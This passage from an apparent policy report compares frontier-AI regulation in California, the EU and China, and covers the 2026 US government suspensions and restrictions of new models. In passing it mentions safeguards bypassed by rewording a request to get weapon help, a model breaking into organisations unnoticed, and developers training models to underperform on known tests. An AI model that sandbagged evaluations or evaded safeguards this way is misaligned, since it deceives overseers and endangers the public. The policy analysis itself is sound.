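The rules mostly address different risks from those in the American laws. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites people to overthrow the state, along with discrimination, false information and violations of privacy or intellectual property. A technical standard from February 2024 sets numerical thresholds for testing this. The company must assemble at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must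 also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.

These pass marks are clearer than anything in SB 53, but they measure how the finished service answers. A company can pass without finding out how much the same model could help a weapon-maker once someone has removed its refusals. This is a problem for leaving extreme risks to government guidance, the approach that the AI Safety Index attributed to Z.ai. The measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, including models used only internally.

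### The regimes compared

| | California | New York and Illinois | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the main duties | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Closely modelled on California's | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Testing | As the company's framework provides | As the company's framework provides | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | Security assessment, mainly of content |
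| Disclosure before release | Public report by the day of release | Similar, with filings to the state in New York | Notice to the Commission; Code signatories also send a model report | Filing with the regulator |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | Broadly as in California | Partly covered, for models meant for the market | Exempt |
| Outside check | None required | Annual audit in Illinois from 2028 | Commission can test; Code normally requires outside evaluators | Regulator reviews the filing |
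| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Depends on the law broken; can include suspension |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model | Can keep a service from launching or suspend it |

A developer that sells the same model in California and Europe has to satisfy both sets of rules, so the stricter rules can affect what it does everywhere. If it evaluates a model for the Commission, for example, its safety team in San Francisco will probably use the results too. The public benefits less than regulators do, because California requires the company to publish only a summary, and much of the more detailed European report stays with the AI Office.

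The rules are weakest on developers' internal use of their models, where the incidents of 2026 happened. China exempts internal use, and Europe's duties depend mainly on a model reaching the market. California covers internal use most directly, but it relies on a company's summary of its own assessment and on an incident rule that may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

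## How voluntary is government review before release in the United States?

No federal law requires a developer to show the government a new model before releasing it. The leading developers do so under agreements that both sides call voluntary. But in June 2026 the government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers, and two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another model.

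### CAISI's agreements

On May 5, 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. The other two, Anthropic and OpenAI, had had agreements since August 2024, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

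Under the agreements, CAISI evaluates models before release and can continue testing them afterwards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which avoids the refusals that hampered SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some work can be done in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models.

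The agreements are meant to inform the government and encourage "voluntary product improvements". NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has published nothing about them that gives CAISI the power to delay a release.

CAISI also has no permanent basis in statute, so the administration can reshape it without asking Congress. By late November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that its new director lost the job within days in April and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in since. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and a tenth of the value of the free Mythos Preview use that Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners.

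CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, but without published results outsiders would notice the extra money and attention and not the softened findings.

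### What the executive order created

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May, a postponement that *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls abrupt. Trump said he did not want the government to slow down innovation.

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to set up a review process. They had to create a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at cyber operations, and choose a score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls this a significant choice because it gives an intelligence agency the leading role in evaluating commercial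 AI. The Commerce Department, which already had the testing agreements, only has to be consulted.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early.

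The 30 days in the order come before the developer gives the model to the other trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as coming just before release. If a company plans to give partners a model on October 1 and release it to the public on November 1, the government could have it from September 1, two months before the public. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage can last, and it doesn't define a trusted partner.

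The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI does test for biological and chemical dangers. The classified threshold also makes planning harder than California's law does. A developer can count its own computing operations to see whether California's law applies, but it has to ask the government whether a model meets the classified threshold, as the law firm Latham & Watkins points out.

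Under the order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. This stops agencies from citing section 3 as their authority for a licence, but it isn't the ban on licensing that people often take it to be. Agencies can still use their existing powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The order also gives companies no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose voluntary review became compulsory could not sue over a breach of the order itself. Ten days after the order was signed, the government used one of its other powers against Anthropic.

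### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners on June 9, 2026, three days before the government acted, according to Asia Times.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, which is why the directive also covered foreign nationals in the United States.

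The US government banned foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes, did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut the models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. It presumably could not check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users in one evening. Because Anthropic sells online worldwide, the ban had the effect of a recall.

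The public knows the government's reason for the directive mainly from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It cited national security without specifying the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said it had received only verbal evidence of this.

Anthropic objected that the problem was narrow and that the flaws the model had found were minor and already known. Other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without anyone bypassing a safeguard. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model's safeguards perfect, so recalling every model with a small gap would halt all new releases.

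If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, suspending Fable 5 did little to protect anyone while OpenAI's model stayed on sale. But a small demonstration can be the first sign of a larger gap, and officials may have had evidence they could not share. Outsiders can't settle this without the government's account.

The government had also helped to test Fable 5 before the launch, as one of several groups that together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the preceding weeks. Taking part in a voluntary review therefore gave Anthropic no assurance that the government would not later intervene.

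The government allowed a partial release on June 26 and lifted the restrictions on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic had to negotiate the commitments it made to the government while its newest models were off the market. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI and warns that developers may need a way to determine their users' nationality.

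Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, but that the directive did not meet this standard.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and Sam Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. The company thought it might have to release the model in stages but did not expect severe restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

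In the last week of June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its next model only to a small group of partners that the government had approved. They cited security concerns and wanted time to test the model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April, but by its own choice.

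OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon's Bedrock platform was one way to get access.

OpenAI described a larger role for the government to its staff than to the public. In a memo on June 25, Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. In its public announcement the next day, the company wrote of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", as quoted by Fortune (2026). That wording means the government was told who the customers were, but not that it approved them.

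Records from a later lawsuit support the version in the memo. The government listed 28 messages to AI companies that identified trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The earliest is dated June 25, the day of Altman's memo and five weeks before the government finished its framework. The latest is from September 17, so the practice continued after GPT-5.6 was available to everyone.

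OpenAI objected publicly to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default", but said a short preview was the best route to a wide release. Late on July 7 it announced a general release on July 9 (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). Press reports said the White House had cleared the launch. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying OpenAI needed no approval or clearance.

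| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Issued a binding export-control directive | Made a request |
| When | Three days after release | Days before release |
| Stated reason | National security, without details | Security testing |
| Effect | No access for anyone at first | Access for about 20 approved companies |
| Company's response | Complied and called the action a misunderstanding | Complied and objected to it as a lasting arrangement |
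| Length of restrictions | 18 days, the last four with partial access | 13 days of limited preview |

### What would refusing have cost?

A request is voluntary if a company can refuse it without being punished. OpenAI received the government's request while Anthropic's models were still off the market, so the company knew what the government could do to a developer that released a model officials were worried about.

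Suppose OpenAI had compared the two outcomes using the periods in the table. Agreeing delayed general sales by 13 days, while a suspension like Anthropic's would have stopped them for 18. If each lost day were equally harmful, refusing would have been the better choice unless the chance of a suspension was above 72 percent (13 divided by 18). But a suspension after launch is worse than a late launch, because customers already rely on the model. If a day of suspension were three times as harmful as a day of delay, the threshold would have fallen to 24 percent. OpenAI also had reason to be cautious because in late June it didn't know how long either restriction would last.

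No public evidence shows that any official threatened OpenAI, and the company had other reasons to agree. It may have thought the testing was useful, wanted good relations with the White House, or welcomed the chance to avoid blame if something went wrong. A company can cooperate willingly even when it knows that refusing would hurt its interests.

The government can also pressure companies as a customer. In February 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred it from selling to the government, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks*. The dispute was about Anthropic's refusal to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, not about testing before release. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation. A California court had earlier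 found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Procurement probably gives the government less leverage than export directives do. Anthropic lost government sales but kept growing, and it still took part in consultations on the review framework. An export directive can cut off every customer's access to a model within hours. Still, the designation showed that the administration would punish a leading developer over a disagreement. A presidential memorandum of June 5 also tightened accountability for companies that supply AI for military use, according to Mintz (2026).

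The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. That fairly describes the pressure on OpenAI in June, though a licence normally has written conditions and some way to appeal. The pressure on other developers since then is harder to judge. Neither the companies nor the government have to disclose who took part, so outsiders cannot identify a company that declined and see what happened to it. OpenAI later submitted its Astra model, and Altman called the process "productive". He may have said so because OpenAI took part willingly, or because he expects to need the same officials' goodwill for the next model.

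### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these companies and Meta had not seen the details when they arrived for a briefing on August 4.

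Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and intended to share it only with selected companies. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public ask for government records, and sued on September 1. The government first responded with 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out.

In September the two sides agreed on what the government would look for, but on October 30 it withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Its list of those records gives the framework's title, *Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models*, its date of July 31 and its length of seven pages. When asked for its legal authority, the government cited a draft of the executive order from May 24, and withheld that too. Bot Mutiny, a small site that reports on AI lawsuits, had found no court ruling on these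 refusals by early November, and the framework was apparently still secret in early December.

The government's main argument was that disclosure could cause grave damage to national security. But a White House official had said in August that the administration would not necessarily publish something just because it was unclassified, which suggests that at least part of the framework was not secret for security reasons. The government still maintained in October that it could not reasonably separate out and release a single passage.

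### Speed and secret knowledge against arbitrary power

The best argument for the government's approach is its speed. The order produced a review process in 60 days, and OpenAI limited its launch within days of the request. Congress has spent far longer on AI without passing a law on frontier models. If a model could break into power stations, a two-week delay would be a small burden by comparison. A government that had to wait for a statute might act only after the damage was done.

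The NSA also knows which American systems are weak and what methods foreign spies use, so it can recognise a dangerous result that a company would overlook. Publishing a test based on that knowledge would help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid the designation.

These are good reasons to keep the benchmark classified but much weaker reasons to hide the rest of the process. Attackers would gain little from knowing how long a review takes, which official decides, how a company can challenge the decision, or what makes a partner trustworthy. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which asked the White House to release the framework, told CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law here.

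Without published criteria, it is also impossible to tell whether the government treats companies alike. Anthropic claims that officials suspended its model over something a rival's model could also do. The difference may have had a good technical reason, but the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and a company in that position will suspect a political motive. Published criteria would protect the government from that suspicion and the company from unfair treatment.

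Secrecy also favours large developers. The biggest could comment on the draft and attend the briefing, while a smaller developer has to decide whether to hand over its most valuable product under terms it may not have read. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that groups from both left and right want it to publish the framework. A company that releases its model's weights has particular reason to want the rules in advance, because it can't withdraw the model if officials object after release.

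The government's choice of which customers get early access is the hardest part to defend. Early access to a strong model is valuable because a company can use it to repair its own software or get ahead of competitors. When Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners, it described its criteria and named the launch partners, though not the more than 40 other organisations given access. The government has published neither names nor criteria. It says the names come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted. That is a fair reason to protect a company's full customer list, but officials could still publish the rules they apply to it.

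A company that wants early access to a model may also want a government contract or an end to an investigation, and an administration, unlike a developer, can influence all three. Nobody has shown that officials chose a partner for political reasons. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that terms known only to a few powerful people are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. Because 28 messages have been withheld in full, neither a rejected company nor a court can yet compare the companies that were accepted with those that were rejected.

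## What could make the duties binding?

Most of a frontier developer's safety promises bind it only as long as it wants to keep them. Five remedies could change that: laws against deceptive business practices, mandatory audits, liability backed by insurance, licensing, and agreements to delay together.

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which combines audits with a power to stop dangerous models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 with co-sponsors including Lori Trahan, a Democrat, but Congress has not passed it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the bill after Democrats won both chambers in November, and might go ahead without Obernolte. The July text would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident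 reports, while Trahan's version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

### Enforcing public promises

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. The White House Accord has no penalties of its own, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the FTC could punish a signatory for breaking a public promise. This remedy suits cases like that of xAI, which published a numerical limit on model dishonesty and then released a model that exceeded it.

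The FTC would have to prove that the company said, omitted or did something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and that this was material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer did. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* sets out this test. The FTC would not have to prove bad intent. According to Stanford Law School, the FTC treats a company's motive as irrelevant in a policy it proposed in July 2026 on AI systems that secretly steer their users.

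Materiality may be the hardest part to prove for a safety promise. Someone who buys a coding assistant may not care whether its developer tested it for help with biological weapons, because the danger falls mostly on other people. The FTC would have a better case if a hospital or bank had chosen the model because of its developer's safety policy. The promise's wording also matters, because the FTC pursues concrete misrepresentations, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It is much easier to show that a company missed a deadline than that its controls were not "robust".

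FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony from executives (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

The main objection is that companies will promise less, which is also a danger of California's law. A company can usually avoid a finding of deception by clearly disclosing what it does. A lawyer worried about the FTC would advise the Accord's signatories to write "will aim to" beside every deadline, not just the one for the board review. The FTC also could not easily have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because Anthropic dropped it openly.

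Lawmakers can decide what AI developers must promise, as California partly does, and leave the FTC to punish companies that lie about keeping those promises. Even without such a law, a modest promise that a company keeps is more useful to customers than an ambitious one it ignores. But punishing lies cannot make a careless company improve if it has been honest about its practices.

### Mandatory audit

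An audit can catch a company breaking its own rules before anyone gets hurt. The Accord requires an audit but does not define what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then audits them. Desai would gain from stricter rules because her own firm sells AI audits, but the missing definition is still a real gap.

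The FRONTIER Act would require two checks. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough. The second check would address the weakness of the Illinois audit, which a company can pass even if its framework sets useless thresholds.

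The developer would choose and pay both the yearly auditor and the verifier. The auditor's fee could not depend on the audit's result, and the developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other. The Commerce Department would license verifiers and could revoke their licences.

A verifier could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine models that only employees use. At least every six months, it would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The public would get a redacted copy, and officials could review redactions that seemed excessive. No official has the power to review the cuts that Anthropic made to METR's report.

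The bill is weaker on follow-up because it does not expressly require the developer to make the recommended corrections, although regulations could. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

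In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King favours licensed verifiers over technical standards written into a statute, because verifiers can update their methods. The strongest objection is that a verifier has little reason to be strict. The developer can hire a different verifier next time, and the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct.

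Without some protection, a single mistake could bankrupt a verifier, so few organisations would take the work. That matters because no independent private market for such checks exists yet, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Losing its licence would also be a severe penalty for an organisation that only does verification. Still, the Commerce Department could assign each verifier and collect its fee from the developer, which would remove much of the verifier's incentive to please the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the government could instead do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

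### Liability with insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to other people, which it can otherwise ignore. In the two-developer game, the public's losses had no effect on whether the developers cut testing.

A victim who sues for negligence usually has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The developer holds most of the evidence. Some victims don't know they have a case, as when Claude broke into two organisations that noticed nothing. Under strict liability, the victim would need to prove only that the model caused the harm. As a middle course, a law could require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care once the victim has shown that its model caused the harm.

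Proposals for liability are less developed than those for audits. A draft bill in the U.S. Senate would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November for AI liability rules and a government power to halt the most dangerous models. A White House task force is considering how existing liability laws apply. The FRONTIER Act would leave states' general laws in place, so ordinary negligence suits could continue, but it would not require developers to carry insurance.

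Damages cannot fully deter a harm that is larger than everything the company owns. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and its new model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can lose no more than $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million. If a safeguard that removes the risk costs $2 billion, that is less than the expected harm it prevents, but the company can expect to save money by going without it.

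Compulsory insurance could change the developer's decision. If the developer had to carry $200 billion of cover, its insurer would pay out $2 billion on average and would charge at least that much. With the $500 million added, going without the safeguard would cost the developer at least $2.5 billion, so it would do better to buy the safeguard. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the developer's work.

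Probably no insurer would sell that much cover for a risk with no history. American nuclear plants, which must carry insurance and share the cost of a major accident, have a combined pool of roughly $16 billion. Liability is therefore better suited to harms that a developer can pay for, on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. Courts could also use it to deter larger harms by awarding extra damages when a small accident nearly became a much larger one. But a company bankrupted by a catastrophe cannot fully compensate the victims, so preventing one requires someone who can act before the release.

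### Licensing and the power to stop a release

Under a licensing system, a developer needs the government's permission before it releases a model. OpenAI publicly supported the idea in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. A 2025 bill would put the Department of Energy, which runs powerful supercomputers and does national security research, in charge of approving new models, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

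The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers over models, though it would not require a licence for each one. If the Secretary made a preliminary determination that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend its release, development or use by staff for up to 45 days. A longer order would require written findings and last 90 days, with renewals. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to produce adequate evidence. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison.

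The bill's new procedure would correct the main fault in the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Institute for Law & AI objects that the government had to improvise with powers not designed for frontier AI, and that Anthropic got no due process. The procedure would be the only lawful way for the executive branch to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though an administration could still try to use export controls for another stated reason.

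A regulator also needs enough experts to judge the models. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework with mandatory CAISI testing in which developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed agency would let dangerous models through under that rule, or delay safe ones if there were no deadline. CAISI's $10 million budget makes either outcome plausible.

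Mistaken delays would be harmful. Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could not review the first 45-day order until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore keep a model off the market two and a half times as long as the 18-day restrictions on Fable 5, and people who needed the model to repair their software would have to wait.

Opponents worry most that licensing would protect the companies already in the lead. A start-up may run out of money during months of review that a large developer can survive. Axios expected Amodei's plan to revive the accusation that Anthropic wants strict rules in order to lock in its dominance.

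Congress could limit this harm by applying the heaviest duties only to the largest companies, as the FRONTIER Act does with its verifiers. An emergency brake would burden newcomers less than a licence, because most of them would never encounter it. But the brake works only if officials learn of the danger in time, whereas a licence requires the developer to justify every release in advance.

### Agreeing to delay together

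An agreement addresses competition because a careful developer no longer loses customers by waiting if every close rival waits too. In a September statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of the three state frontier laws urged developers to coordinate their pace. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei's proposal that month included possible limits on computing power, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

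Each company would need to know that the others had slowed down. Electricity use can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Someone with access to the company's records would have to check, which is one reason Amodei wants embedded evaluators.

In the United States, such an agreement could also break antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a formal pause might count as an agreement to limit output. Safety may not be a defence, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding endangered the public.

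Written commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause credible, but they also make it legally dangerous because they are strong evidence of an agreement. Felstead thinks companies could more easily defend a looser arrangement in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor, and the auditor triggers the pauses. Even then, one company's failed test would hold back another company's product.

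AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Ferguson was also suspicious, saying that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*).

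There is some reason to be suspicious of safety agreements among AI developers, because they could become agreements not to compete on safety. European carmakers once worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*.

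Official guidance might be enough for narrower cooperation. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. Just Security objects that this often takes months, though ProMarket notes that the department moved faster for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. A favourable review would not stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

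Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring every developer to stop at a specified threshold, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. The law would also bind American companies that refused to join an agreement. Binding foreign companies would require a treaty with inspections. Until then, a pause can safely last only about as long as the participants' lead over outsiders.

### One week before launch

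Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue plans to launch a model next Monday. Today a tester finds that simply rewording a request gets past the model's safeguards, and that the model then gives a novice serious help with a biological weapon. The company's framework forbids releasing a model in that condition, but a rival is about to launch a similar one.

The FTC would probably not act before Monday, but the company's lawyers would still warn that launching with the framework still on its website would risk a deception case. The company could keep its promise, or prominently withdraw it this week and launch anyway. The second choice might be legal under the FTC's rules, and customers would at least know about it.

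A verifier that was already watching the tests would learn of the problem at once. If it judged the risk imminent, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary by Thursday or so. But the FRONTIER Act gives verifiers access on request, and does not expressly require a developer to volunteer a bad result. A verifier that last visited in the spring might not learn of the problem until the launch, when the company would have to publish its risk assessment results.

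If a developer were liable for harm its model caused, the tester's finding would become evidence against it. A developer that launched after reading the finding would struggle to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care, and an insurer that learned of the finding might refuse to cover the release. But liability might also lead the developer to stop running tests so close to launch, and the threat of damages would hardly deter a company that was nearly bankrupt.

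A licensing authority could refuse permission until the company had repaired the safeguards and repeated the tests. If the authority had already approved the model, it would need a rule requiring the developer to report new dangers. Once an official knows of the danger, the FRONTIER Act offers the surest remedy, because the Commerce Secretary could suspend the launch that same day.

Under an agreement to delay, the developer would notify its rivals, and they would check their own models for the same weakness and hold back any that had it. The developer could then repair its model without losing customers to them. But the companies would need to have signed the agreement and settled whether it was legal well before this week, and a developer that had never joined could still launch on Monday.
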